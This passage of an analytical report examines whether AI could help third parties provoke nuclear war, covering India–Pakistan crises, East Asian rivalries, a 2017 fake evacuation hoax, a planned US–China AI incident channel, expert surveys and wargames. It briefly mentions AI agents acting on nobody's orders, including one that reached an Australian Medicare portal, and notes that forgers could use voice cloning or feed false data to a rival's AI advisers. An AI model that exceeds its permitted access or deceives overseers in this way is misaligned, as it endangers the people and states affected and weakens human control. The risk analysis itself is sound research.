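On the reading most favourable to the catalytic argument, militants acting alone completed the first four links twice in six years, using a bomb in one attack and guns in the other. AI would help a group that wanted to frame an innocent state, but in Kashmir India already suspects Pakistan. Having more time to investigate didn't prevent India's strikes. India had 12 days after one attack and 15 after the other, and seems to have spent them deciding how to punish Pakistan more than whether Pakistan was to blame.

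Restraint was strongest at the nuclear link. In 2025 India accepted the loss of several aircraft and Pakistan accepted strikes deep in its territory. Such losses might once have seemed likely to cause a much larger war, but the two states stopped fighting after four days. McClafferty's interviews suggest that fear of nuclear war and confidence in each other's restraint both contributed.

Two crises are too few to show that the risk is small. Suppose each had a one-in-five chance of ending in nuclear use, a number invented for illustration. There would still be a 64% chance that neither did. The conventional fighting was much heavier in 2025 than in 2019, and Clary expects future crises to become more severe. Both governments declared victory in 2025, and *One Year After Pahalgam* (Pervaiz, 2026) examines how such competing accounts could affect the next crisis. If each government has learned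 that it can strike harder without causing a nuclear war, the next armed group to provoke them may start a more dangerous fight, even if it uses the same weapons as earlier groups.

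## East Asia

The United States has two nuclear-armed rivals in East Asia, China and North Korea. A war with either could begin with a dispute involving Taiwan, South Korea or Japan, none of which has nuclear weapons. The United States has treaties to defend South Korea and Japan. It has no such treaty with Taiwan, but it might fight for Taiwan anyway. These ties make it hard to say who counts as an outsider. (RAND also chose this region for its 2020 wargame on thinking machines and deterrence.)

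### Possible third parties

Most East Asian states with a reason to provoke a war already belong to one side. North Korea, for example, has defence treaties with both China and Russia. The third party is therefore less obvious than in Kashmir, where it would be an armed group.

| Rivalry | Clear third parties | Borderline cases |
|---|---|---|
| United States–China | Terrorist or criminal groups; AI agents acting on nobody's orders | Taiwan, Japan and South Korea on the American side; North Korea and perhaps Russia on the Chinese side |
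| United States–North Korea | Terrorist or criminal groups; AI agents acting on nobody's orders | South Korea and Japan on the American side; China and Russia on the North Korean side |

An ally that draws its patron into a war is a borderline case of catalytic war. Suppose South Korea answers a North Korean artillery attack by sending drones against missile sites in the North without telling Washington. North Korea assumes the United States approved the raid and readies its nuclear weapons. South Korea is a US ally, so it is not strictly a third party. But its government made the decision alone, and two nuclear-armed states are now in a conflict that neither chose.

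This differs from a catalytic plot because South Korea has not disguised its attack as anyone else's. The United States may join the war because it promised to, knowing who did what. Better attribution wouldn't prevent that, though closer consultation between the allies might. The case would be much closer to catalytic escalation if the ally deceived its patron, for instance by forging evidence that China had attacked an American ship.

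AI could make such cases more common. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) argues that AI-enabled weapons give technologically limited states, including those without nuclear weapons, new ways to disrupt an opponent's forces, and could threaten nuclear command systems. A US ally could then do damage that a rival would once have expected only from the United States.

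### Hayes on terrorism and nuclear war

In his 2018 essay, Hayes asks how a terrorist attack in Northeast Asia could contribute to a nuclear war that no government had planned. His subject is nuclear terrorism, not AI. He considers attackers who credibly threaten a nuclear or radiological attack, set off a nuclear device, or release radiation from a reactor or its spent fuel. They might also use a cyberattack to worsen the damage.

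Few groups could build or buy a nuclear weapon. Hayes names al-Qaeda and Islamic State among the few that have shown the necessary organisation and tried to acquire the skills and materials. The region has a precedent in the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. In 1994 a member visited Moscow several times with $15 million in cash, hoping to buy a warhead.

Attacks on nuclear facilities are more common. Hayes cites a survey that found 80 actual or planned attacks worldwide between 1961 and 2016. It classified 32 of them as substantial threats, and insiders were involved in 44% of those. Even so, the terrorism scholar Martha Crenshaw told Hayes that conventional terrorism seems to serve these groups well enough.

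Hayes thinks attackers could get into nuclear facilities in Northeast Asia by recruiting, bribing or threatening staff. They could also use drones or hack a reactor's computers. Hackers have already attacked reactors in South Korea, although their identity is uncertain. High-level meetings are another target, and Japan hosts more than ten a year.

Timing would matter more than the target. Hayes expects an attack to have the most influence when nuclear-armed states are already close to war, or when a disaster like the one at Fukushima has overwhelmed officials. Each state might then relax its safeguards against unauthorised use so that its forces could fire quickly if ordered. Its rivals might see this as preparation for an attack and relax theirs too.

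Hayes also considers who would be blamed if outsiders carried out the attack. After an attack in China, Russia or North Korea, suspicion would fall on the other two and on the United States. After one in Japan or South Korea, it could fall on China, North Korea, Russia or the other American ally. Many Japanese would first suspect an association of pro-North Korean residents.

Having several suspects might make a government hesitate or, in a case Hayes describes, make the conflict worse. If a submarine attacked an aircraft carrier group and the victim couldn't tell whose it was, the victim might destroy every nearby submarine that threatened its nuclear forces. It would then be at war with two countries instead of one.

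On Hayes's evidence, Japan and South Korea look most exposed to a false accusation, though he doesn't rank the states himself. An attack there could throw suspicion on four other states. North Korea may be the most likely to respond dangerously. It has a simple command system built around one leader, and Hayes thinks it prioritises being able to use its weapons over preventing unauthorised use. China's nuclear and conventional forces share communications, and an attack on these could create the confusion about motives that Acton describes.

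Hayes thinks "trigger" is a better word than "catalyst" for what the terrorists do, because a catalyst survives the reaction and terrorists who attacked a nuclear-armed state would almost certainly not survive its response. Their attack would also be more likely to cause a conventional war first, and other things would have to go wrong before anyone used a nuclear weapon. Hayes calls a deliberate catalytic strike by a nuclear-armed state "highly irrational" if others could retaliate against that state.

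The attacks on nuclear facilities have happened, but the path from such an attack to nuclear war is hypothetical. Hayes reports estimates that the chance of nuclear war is 0.1% to 1% a year, but says they have no objective basis. He also grants that an attack could lead rivals to stand down and hunt for the terrorists together, though he thinks, based on intuition, that this is much less likely.

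### What Chinese and Korean authors fear from AI

SIPRI held its East Asian workshop with a Chinese research institute in Beijing in September 2018 and published the contributions in a 2019 volume edited by Lora Saalman. One participant argued that every state in the region could count as equivalent to a nuclear power because each affects the others' stability. But most of the fears in the volume are about what a stronger rival could do.

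China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States and relies on what Chinese strategists call "first-strike uncertainty". An attacker can't be sure of destroying every missile, so it has to expect retaliation. Li Xiang, a Chinese contributor, fears that AI could remove this uncertainty by learning from satellite images how China's mobile missiles move and where they launch from. China would then have to keep its weapons on higher alert, and both countries would have more reason to strike first.

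Li cites a 2017 American study in which researchers trained an image-recognition system on 2,200 satellite pictures of air-defence missile sites. The system found Chinese sites with about 90% accuracy in 42 minutes, a search that would have taken a person nearly 60 hours. Fixed sites, however, are much easier to find than launchers that move and hide. Li notes that the system struggled with camouflage, and suggests that China could also use AI to plan better routes and decoys.

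The Chinese analysts Saalman studied fear that a fast, stealthy American strike could destroy China's forces before anyone noticed it, a concern more relevant to catalytic escalation. They worry much more about false negatives, in which a warning system misses a real attack, than about false positives, in which it reports an attack that isn't happening. American analysts tend to worry about false positives.

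A state that fears missing an attack may make its warning system more sensitive, which would help someone trying to fake an attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system scores each signal out of 100 and raises the alarm at 90, missing one attack in ten and giving one false alarm a year. If officers lower the threshold to 70, it might miss only one attack in a hundred but give ten false alarms a year. A forged signal would also need to score only 70. Saalman warns more generally that fear of false negatives could lead China to automate more and produce a false positive.

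Her evidence is a review of 904 Chinese articles, papers and books, many of them from universities and technical institutes. She found that the technical writing contained very little discussion of keeping a human in the loop. This is good evidence about what Chinese engineers were working on in 2019, but weaker evidence about how China's leaders would treat a warning. China's official position in favour of human control also came later.

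Other Chinese authors in the volume are less specific. Cai Cuihong argues that "psychological anxiety" about a rival's AI could itself escalate a conflict, which is similar to Geist and Lohn's argument about fear. Jiang Tianjiao warns that autonomous weapons such as underwater drones could increase the risk of an accidental launch.

Li also sees some benefits. Better recognition of submarines could prevent a navy from mistakenly sinking one that carries nuclear missiles, and AI could make it easier to trace a cyberattack. Li expects AI to make cyberspace more stable if two rivals have similar capabilities, and less stable if only one has them. This is encouraging for the United States and China, but not for a country like North Korea that is far behind its main rival.

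Scholars who write about Korea are more cautious about what AI could do there. The South Korean scholar Hwang Ji-Hwan found that military AI was at an early stage in the South, which lacked data and investment. North Korean research imitated work done abroad, though Hwang expected both countries to use AI in their armed forces soon.

Su Fei, a Chinese contributor, worried that North Korea could use AI to find unknown flaws in South Korean and American computers, perhaps including those in nuclear command systems. South Korea might then be less confident that the United States could protect it with nuclear weapons. South Korea was also setting up a drone unit to watch the North's nuclear and missile sites, which could attack with swarms in a war. Su thought that technical limits kept the nuclear risk small for now.

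Su also mentions an American debate about "left of launch" cyberattacks, which would disable North Korean missiles before launch. These attacks involve no third party, but the idea could help one, because if North Korea expects such attacks, it could readily blame the United States for any unexplained fault in its missiles, including one caused by a criminal's malware.

### The fake evacuation order of 2017

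On 21 September 2017, people connected with the American forces in South Korea received text and Facebook messages saying that an evacuation had begun. Air Force Times' *U.S. Forces Korea* (2017) reports that the text was presented as a "USFK Official Alert", using the American command's initials. It was aimed at family members and at civilian staff without essential emergency duties.

The messages came after North Korea's nuclear test on 3 September and two days after President Trump threatened at the United Nations to "totally destroy" the country if the United States was forced to defend itself or its allies. The American forces practise an evacuation twice a year but had not ordered a real one since the Korean War.

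The main danger was that North Korea might notice families leaving in response to the false messages, since a government that expects a war has good reason to move families out and leave its troops in place. Hayes (2018), in *US Forces Korea*, writes that the start of an evacuation is a possible sign that the United States intends to use force, and that observers worried about how North Korea might interpret the false messages. If enough families had gone to the airport, a forger could therefore have deceived North Korea without sending it anything.

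Fake evacuation messages reached only "a handful" of service members and relatives, according to Stars and Stripes' *US Forces Korea warns of fake evacuation messages* (2017), although the command couldn't count the recipients accurately. People reported the messages through the chain of command and on social media, and news of the hoax had spread within an hour. US Forces Korea then said on its Facebook page that it hadn't sent them, and told people to check any evacuation notice with their service member or an evacuation representative. Its spokesman said nobody was known to have acted on the messages, except to report them.

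The command opened an investigation, according to *U.S. army probes fake evacuation orders sent to U.S. military, families* (Yang, 2017, Reuters). The reports from that week don't identify the sender, so it could have been North Korea, a prankster or someone who wanted a war. Someone has carried out this kind of deception, then, but only on a small scale. There is no sign that the hoax led North Korea to believe an attack was coming or to change what its forces were doing.

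The hoax didn't need AI, but a forger today could use it to clone a voice and write a different message for each family, making the hoax harder to spot. Families could still protect themselves by calling their representative on a number they already had, since the forger couldn't answer that phone. To alarm North Korea, the forger would need many families to leave before the command could correct the story, but a larger hoax would also reach more people who might report it.

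### AI in the region's forces

South Korea seems to have adopted military AI quickly since Hwang described its early projects. In a policy brief listed in APLN's *Disruptive Technologies and Nuclear Risks*, Suon Choi argues that this rapid adoption is changing the strategic situation on the Korean Peninsula.

The United States has said publicly that it plans to use AI to support its nuclear commanders. China is much less open, and what outsiders know comes mostly from technical papers and media reports. None of this shows how either country's warning software works today. There is even less evidence on North Korea. The SIPRI volume relies on university papers about detecting network intruders and guiding robots, and on products such as speech-recognition software. These show an interest in the technology but can't show whether AI has any role in North Korea's nuclear forces.

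### The US–China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China first tried to set up a way to discuss AI emergencies in 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes a meeting in Switzerland at which the Chinese delegation dismissed American fears of runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. The two presidents agreed on a statement about human control of nuclear weapons later that year, but the Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks. It changed its mind in 2026, after the American company Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities.

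At their September 2026 summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold regular talks. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese government writes "AI".

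According to Arab48's Arabic-language report on the agreement (2026), the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said before the summit that the two sides had discussed uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. The report adds that the White House document doesn't specify which agencies would run the channel or what kinds of incident it would cover. Both dangers Bessent mentioned could involve a third party, so the channel may be the closest thing to an official measure against catalytic escalation between these two rivals.

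By mid-November, the channel still didn't seem to be operating. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports Bessent saying that the two governments had established the dialogue and were still establishing the channel. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) also described the channel as under development.

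Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* had different ideas of what the channel should cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected a warning if an AI agent broke into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thought the two sides would focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said that word of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

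The channel would be most useful at the belief link. Suppose an American company's AI agent gets into a Chinese military network without anyone ordering it to. If Washington warns Beijing before China finds the intruder, China already has an innocent explanation when it does. An early warning is also more believable than a denial made after China accuses the United States, though a guilty government could send an early warning too. Washington could support its story with the company's records, but Triolo notes that the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

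The channel could also give leaders a reason to delay a military response while they checked the explanation. It would do little to prevent the attempt, and it could interrupt the execution only if the warning arrived while the agent was still active. By the time someone was about to use a nuclear weapon, leaders would probably need a different kind of conversation.

A government also can't pass on a warning it hasn't received. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about its agent's access to the Medicare portal. Triolo says both countries would first need rules requiring companies to report serious incidents at home. Even then, no company would report a terrorist group that ran a freely available model on the group's own computers. The two governments could still use the channel to compare evidence after such an attack, if they agreed that it covered attacks by outsiders.

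The agreement also includes only two governments. If a criminal gang or a stray AI agent damaged North Korea's missile network, the channel would help only if Beijing passed on an American explanation and North Korea believed it.

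## What expert judgement and scenarios can show

No catalytic nuclear war has ever happened, so nobody can calculate the risk from past cases. Researchers have instead asked experts how likely a nuclear disaster is, or written scenarios about how one might begin. The largest survey of nuclear experts, from 2024, included almost no questions about third parties. The main scenarios that involve third parties do not include probabilities.

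### Workshops, surveys and forecasting panels

People discussing a problem in a workshop, such as the three RAND held in 2017, can think of possibilities and objections that none of them would have found alone. But a workshop is a poor way to find out how many people hold a view, because a confident or senior participant can sway the others.

In a structured survey, experts answer the same questions separately, so the organisers can measure how much they disagree. The results can show what experts believe about catalytic war, but not whether they are right.

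Members of a forecasting panel give probabilities for precisely defined events, and the organisers score these forecasts once the outcomes are known. People who have done unusually well in such contests are called "superforecasters". Their record is a reason to trust their forecasts, and most experts have no such record. But as Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, most of the evidence for superforecasters' skill comes from questions about the next one to six months.

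Forecasts about rare events are also hard to score. In a 2005 survey named after the American senator Richard Lugar, 79 security experts gave a median 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack came, but that doesn't show the estimate was wrong, because a 20% chance of an attack leaves an 80% chance of none. Similarly, if there is no nuclear war by 2045, forecasts of 1% and 10% will both look right.

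Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, explore the limits of expert judgement using surveys from 1988 and 1997. In 1997, 11 nuclear experts gave a median 29% chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat within 50 years, and 23 non-experts gave a median of 30%. These groups are tiny, but nuclear expertise seems to have made little difference to the forecasts.

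### The 2024 survey of nuclear risk

Williams, Karger and their co-authors combined a survey with a forecasting panel. They recruited 41 superforecasters and 110 experts. The experts needed at least five years' relevant experience, or two years and a relevant graduate degree. Participants first estimated the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, defined as nuclear weapons killing more than 10 million people within five years, and considered what might cause one. A few months later, they judged policies for preventing such a catastrophe. The median participant spent nine hours on the two rounds.

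The table gives the median forecasts, with the range of the middle half of the answers in brackets.

| Event | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2045 | 5% (1–18.5%) | 1% (0.15–2.3%) |
| Inadvertent nuclear detonation before 2030 | 1.3% (0.1–10%) | 0.1% (0.01–0.5%) |
| Deliberate nuclear detonation before 2030, excluding tests | 1% (0.1–10%) | 0.5% (0.1–2%) |
| Non-state group acquires nuclear weapons before 2030 | 1% (0.002–5%) | 0.3% (0.1–1.4%) |

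The "inadvertent" detonation comes closest to catalytic nuclear war. Williams and colleagues define it as one in which the attacker "mistakenly concludes that it is under attack" and launches what it believes is a counterattack. This definition covers a state deceived by a forger as well as one that misreads a malfunction or the weather, but their examples don't include deliberate deception.

Catalytic risk could also be higher than this figure. If an armed group provoked a conventional war, and one side later used a nuclear weapon while understanding the situation accurately, the detonation would count as deliberate, so the figure would not include it.

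The experts disagreed too much for their forecasts to reveal a modest effect of AI. Suppose, for illustration, that outsiders account for a tenth of the experts' 1.3% estimate and that AI doubles this part. The total would rise only to 1.43%, while the middle half of the experts' answers runs from 0.1% to 10%.

One question concerned a possible third party. Participants who answered questions about India and Pakistan estimated the chance that, before 2030, a terrorist attack would kill at least 30 people in India and India would blame terrorists based in Pakistan. The median participant said such an attack would not change their forecast of nuclear catastrophe.

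They didn't necessarily think these attacks were harmless. Someone who already expects an attack learns little from being told it will happen. For example, a participant who was 90% sure of an attack could raise their forecast of catastrophe by no more than a ninth without contradicting their earlier forecasts.

The thresholds also exclude the most relevant recent case. The Pahalgam gunmen killed 26 people in 2025, four fewer than required, and India and Pakistan then fought for four days. The fighting killed too few people to meet the threshold in another question, which was about a conflict between the two countries with more than 500 deaths in a year. The median expert had given such a conflict a 20% chance before 2030 and thought it would raise the risk of catastrophe by about 40%.

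Williams and colleagues asked about AI partly by having experts and superforecasters estimate the effect of a policy under which the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France would agree on how to assess the risks of AI in NC3 and suspend the most dangerous uses. The median expert thought this would reduce the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 20%, and the median superforecaster 7%. Experts seem to think AI in command systems contributes to this risk, but the question doesn't distinguish deception by an outsider from an ordinary software error.

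These percentages may also be too high, because a policy can easily look more effective when people consider it alone. Multiplying the experts' median estimates for the survey's six general policies gives a combined reduction of about 65%, but when experts considered the six together, their median estimate was 50%. The gap could also arise because the policies overlap, or because medians from separate questions don't have to multiply to the median for the combination.

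None of the 110 experts lived in China or Russia, and only one was born in China. The survey was in English, and most experts worked at universities or think tanks. This is a serious gap for the catalytic argument, which depends on how governments, including those of China and Russia, would interpret and respond to an attack.

### Surveys about technology

Onderco and Zutt asked more directly about technology in *Emerging technology and nuclear security* (2021), for which they surveyed 85 experts and interviewed 14 decision-makers. They concluded that emerging technologies increase nuclear risk and weaken deterrence, though they also saw some benefits. Jaeck, who took inspiration from their work, says the participants were mainly from the West.

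The conclusion gives the direction of the effect but not its size, and it covers emerging technologies in general. VCDNP's *Emerging Technology and Nuclear Security* (2020), an account of a webinar where Onderco and Zutt presented their findings, lists cyber tools and hypersonic weapons among these technologies, along with AI. Agreement that the technologies are dangerous as a group only weakly supports the claim that AI would help an outsider start a war.

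*Emerging technologies and nuclear stability* (Favaro, 2021) introduces a King's College London report that is more specific about the tools. According to the European Leadership Network, experts rated groups of technologies by their possible impact and how feasible they would be to use. The most worrying group included deepfakes and systems that jam or spoof satellites. These tools are useful for the kind of deception Johnson describes, but the ratings don't indicate who would use them. The experts also expected the tools to escalate an existing crisis, which does not show that the tools could start one.

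Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a pilot study that compared skilled forecasters' and subject experts' estimates of the probability of nuclear use and further escalation. Its organisers treated the amount of disagreement as a sign of how uncertain the forecasts were. This is a sensible way to read all these surveys, because a median alone can make a divided group look confident.

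### What makes a scenario disciplined

A scenario describes how something might happen. In *Counterfactual thinking & nuclear risk in the digital age*, Johnson (2022) defends scenarios as a way to challenge officials who assume they can control a nuclear crisis. He adapts rules from Philip Tetlock, who also worked on the 2024 survey, and Aaron Belkin. A disciplined scenario should:

- state the starting event, the outcome and the links between them, including what else would change along the way
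- fit known facts, established theory and any relevant statistics
- separate what is already fairly certain, such as a technology nearing deployment, from what is a guess
- lead to a prediction that evidence could prove wrong
- keep the chain of events short, because every extra step gives something else a chance to intervene.

Johnson deliberately gives no probabilities because, he argues, there is too little data on nuclear war, its causes interact in ways statistical models can't capture, and people are poor at judging how events are related. These are good reasons not to invent a number, but a scenario without a probability can show only that a path to war is possible.

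Two of the article's three scenarios involve a third party. In one, Russian proxies flood social media with false information about Chinese missile movements during a crisis between the United States and China. The crisis ends with a Chinese first strike on American forces in the region. In the other, an unidentified group launches a cyberattack on American and Chinese early-warning satellites early in a South China Sea conflict, and each state blames the other. The United States raises its nuclear alert level and attacks China's conventional command network with malware, which accidentally disables part of the nuclear network too. China thinks this was intentional, hands some launch authority to an AI-powered system, and fires nuclear weapons at American bases in Guam.

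The satellite scenario meets some of Johnson's rules better than others. Its steps are clear, and satellites that serve both nuclear and conventional forces exist. But it depends on a long chain of events, and Johnson stipulates that nobody can trace the original attack, which removes the most obvious way for the plan to fail.

The South China Sea scenario also does not show how much the outsider contributes. By the time China fires, the United States really has attacked its command network. The two countries were already in conflict, so the United States might have done this without the outsider. In the article's first scenario, an American intrusion into Chinese command networks helps cause a major crisis without any third party. To isolate the outsider's effect, Johnson would need to compare the South China Sea conflict with the same conflict without the satellite attack.

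Johnson's hypothesis raises a similar problem. He proposes that nuclear rivals are "more likely" to use force in ways that could lead to nuclear war if they have disruptive new technology. He argues that his first scenario supports this because it couldn't happen without such technology. But the scenario shows only that the technology creates one possible path to nuclear war. To show that war has become more likely overall, he would also have to consider the paths that exist without the technology and those it might close, for instance by exposing false alarms.

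Scenarios are more useful for finding ways to interrupt the chain of events. In this one, the attack on the satellites might cause less alarm if each country had a separate way to check for missiles. The malware could not have disabled the nuclear network if the two networks had been properly separated. Countries could make both improvements without knowing how likely the scenario is. A scenario can also suggest questions to test, such as whether officials who saw this evidence in a game would blame their rival.

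### Why a detailed story seems likelier than it is

A detailed story can't be more likely than a general version of it, since the general version happens whenever the detailed one does. People often make the conjunction error of thinking the detailed version is more likely, because the details explain how the event could happen.

A scenario can become more vivid as details are added, even though the details make it less likely. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 crises between the United States and China, ten end in nuclear use. An outsider helps cause the escalation in three of those ten, and in one of the three it does so by attacking satellites. The chance that a crisis ends in nuclear use is therefore 1%, the chance that it does so partly because of an outsider is 0.3%, and the chance that it does so partly because an outsider attacked satellites is 0.1%.

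A scenario can also be unlikely even when each of its steps sounds likely. If it needs seven steps, and each has an 80% chance once the previous ones have occurred, the chance of all seven is 21%.

Johnson knows that vivid, narrow descriptions make people more confident that an event could happen, and he wants to use this "to good effect" to widen what policymakers consider possible. That is reasonable if an official thinks nuclear war is impossible, but a bad idea if the official has to divide money between this danger and faulty chips.

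Experts who have plenty of time also make mistakes with probability. Williams and colleagues dropped at least one forecast from 50 of their 151 participants because it was inconsistent or contradicted the participant's written reasoning. Some participants, for instance, thought the risk of catastrophe would be lower if an event happened and also lower if it didn't. The dropped forecasts were fewer than 5% of the forecasts analysed.

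Median forecasts from different surveys can be inconsistent. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 forecasters about various catastrophes. The median superforecaster gave a 1.8% chance that nuclear weapons would reduce the human population by at least 10% by 2050. In the 2024 survey, the median was 1% for a catastrophe with more than 10 million deaths by 2045. Killing a tenth of humanity would mean about 800 million deaths, so the far worse event received the higher forecast. The later deadline doesn't fully explain the difference, because the forecast is also higher per year. The two groups weren't identical, so individual forecasters may not have contradicted themselves, but differences of a percentage point shouldn't carry much weight.

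Survey organisers can reduce the conjunction error by asking people to divide a fixed total among the possibilities. Williams and colleagues asked participants to suppose that a nuclear catastrophe had occurred and to divide 100% among the rivalries that might have caused it. Participants persuaded by a story about Taiwan could then raise one rivalry's share only by lowering another's. The same method would work for causes such as third-party deception, malfunctions, misread exercises and deliberate attacks.

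It wouldn't remove every bias. Experts who chose to answer questions about Korea gave the Korean Peninsula a median share of 28%, compared with 20% among the other experts. The higher figure may reflect greater knowledge of the danger or just familiarity with more stories about it.

### Experts who rely on the same sources

Agreement among a hundred experts is less convincing if they have all read the same few papers. Suppose, hypothetically, that their errors have a correlation of 0.3, meaning they tend modestly to be wrong in the same direction. Averaging 110 such forecasts is then only as accurate as averaging about three independent ones: 110 ÷ (1 + 109 × 0.3) = 3.3. With 1,000 experts, the result would still be 3.3, so a larger survey doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

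Williams and colleagues tried to recruit people with different opinions by asking experts to nominate two colleagues who would largely agree with them and two who would largely disagree. But they also gave participants information sheets, so many participants may have started from the same evidence. The sheet on inadvertent detonation included six lists of nuclear close calls. The longest had 24 incidents, and the shortest, by Bruno Tertrais, had three in which he said leaders had very seriously considered using nuclear weapons.

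Some participants explained their forecasts using counts like these. One forecast 5%, based on about one close call every three years. Another started from "20-odd" close calls since the 1950s but ended below 1%. If the longer lists include incidents that were never very dangerous, the same mistake could affect many forecasts, even though the forecasters never spoke to each other.

The organisers also scored participants on how well they predicted the median expert's answers, because the real outcomes won't be known for years. Among the third of experts who scored worst on the question about catastrophe, the median forecast of catastrophe was 25%, compared with 2% among the best third. There is some evidence that people who are good at predicting others' answers also forecast real events well. But the score can't reveal a mistake that most experts share, and someone who had noticed a danger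 everyone else missed could score badly.

A simpler problem with the literature on catalytic war is that much of it comes from Johnson, and a reader could easily mistake six publications by him or about his book for six separate warnings. His 2021 article, its shorter version for the Modern War Institute, his 2022 article and his 2023 book all make versions of the same argument. The satellite scenario closely resembles the 2021 scenario about a cyber false flag, and the scenario with Russian proxies resembles the 2021 one about fabricated missile movements. The other two publications, NTI's account of its seminar and the review in Arms Control Today, are both about the book.

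The older works that Johnson cites for his definitions don't add much evidence either. Kobe and Kahn wrote in the early 1960s, before anyone could study the effect of modern AI.

The hijacked-drone scenario by Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green could better serve as independent support, because they published it before Johnson's article and proposed a different mechanism, but it is still imagined. Lindsay's low rating for third-party deception counts against the catalytic argument, but it is also his own judgement.

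## What wargames and experiments show

In a wargame, players make the decisions that a scenario's author would otherwise make, and the organisers can change one fact for some players to see whether their choices differ. Researchers have run such games about AI and about cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. The games are fairly informative about military response and nuclear use, but much less so about whether leaders would blame the wrong state.

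### Hacking a rival's nuclear command system

Schneider and colleagues divided their 580 players into 115 teams of four to six, each acting as the cabinet of an invented country called Our State. The players included students, naval officers, diplomats and technology workers. Most were American, and 16% said they had nuclear expertise.

In the first scenario, a nuclear-armed neighbour called Other State stirs up a revolt in a disputed region and claims the territory. In the second, it invades, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. Each team wrote one plan per scenario. Nobody played Other State, and the organisers did not work out what would have happened next, so every team faced the same situation.

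The organisers varied two facts at random. Some teams had an "exploit", a way into Other State's NC3 that would probably stop it from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Some had a "vulnerability", meaning Other State had the same kind of access to their NC3.

| Team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
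|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and 9% (about ten teams) did in the second. Because so few teams used them, a few different decisions would have changed the percentages in the last column a lot.

Teams with only a vulnerability never fired early, contrary to the "use or lose" argument that teams would do so if they feared losing control of their weapons. Many players on these teams said the vulnerability made them more cautious about nuclear weapons, partly because they doubted the weapons would work.

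This is the best experimental evidence against the "use or lose" argument, but it applies only partly to a catalytic attack. The vulnerable teams knew that Other State could disable their command system, but Other State hadn't yet done so. A victim of a catalytic attack might face a radar that had already failed. The organisers also told teams who had access to their system, so nobody could blame the wrong state.

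The exploit encouraged more aggressive plans. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote about attacking Other State's nuclear forces. Of these, 39 relied on hacking its NC3, and 19 combined the hack with other attacks, such as air strikes. More than 30% of the teams without an exploit still wrote one into their plans. Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in a cyberweapon was more dangerous than fear of one.

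If they are right, a third party might make B more willing to attack by secretly giving B a way into C's command network, without having to frame anybody. The game did not test this, and B might suspect a trap.

Many teams with a vulnerability tried to protect their ability to retaliate by giving launch authority to lower-level commanders or to machines. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3, and planned to announce the order as a deterrent. Under this order, an outsider could cause a nuclear launch with a cyberattack alone. Announcing it might deter Other State, but could also help someone who wanted to start a war.

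Earlier research had found that cyber operations rarely affect how states behave. Schneider and colleagues wanted to see whether even an extreme case would, so they made the exploit more powerful than a real one would probably be. The two states were also equally strong, unlike most real rivals. No hidden third party took part, and the organisers did not vary the use of AI, although some teams chose to automate launches.

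### Facing a rival that uses AI

*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, reports on two games that CSIS ran in early 2023. All 29 players had at least ten years' experience in national security. They played Green State, a nuclear power whose ally, Orange State, was in a dispute with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. Orange State was openly involved, and no hidden outsider took part.

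One group of players knew how extensively Purple State used AI in its armed forces and government, while the other knew that it used AI but not how much or for what. The groups otherwise had the same information. The organisers had scripted Purple State's moves so that it escalated in each of three rounds, whatever the players did. It began with a territorial dispute, then fired missiles at Orange State, killing four Green State advisers. In the last round, it attacked Green State's early-warning radars and intelligence satellites with conventional weapons and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

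The groups differed little in their overall strategy or in how they rated the risk of nuclear war. But in the last round, the players who knew less about Purple State's AI responded with significantly more force, hoping that a strong conventional attack would persuade Purple State to stop. This gives some support to Geist and Lohn's argument that uncertainty about a rival's AI can be dangerous in itself.

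Neither group responded with nuclear weapons, even after losing radars and satellites. But the players had to choose from a fixed list of responses, so this is only weak evidence that attacks on warning systems don't lead directly to nuclear use.

CSIS concluded that AI "does not pose risks on its own", but the games can't show this. Purple State had AI in both groups, so the games compared two levels of knowledge about AI. CSIS recommends adding a group whose rival has no AI. The games were also too small to detect moderate effects. With 14 or 15 players in each group, they would have an 80% chance of finding a difference only if the average answers differed by slightly more than one standard deviation. The players also discussed the crisis within their groups, so one persuasive person could have influenced several answers.

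Some players wanted to slow the crisis by deceiving the AI systems that advised Purple State's leaders. If real governments did this, a third party's forgeries would be harder to recognise, because a state that found false data in its systems would have good reason to blame its rival.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, used a wargame to explore conventional conflict between forces with AI and autonomous systems. The speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had to show resolve. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis.

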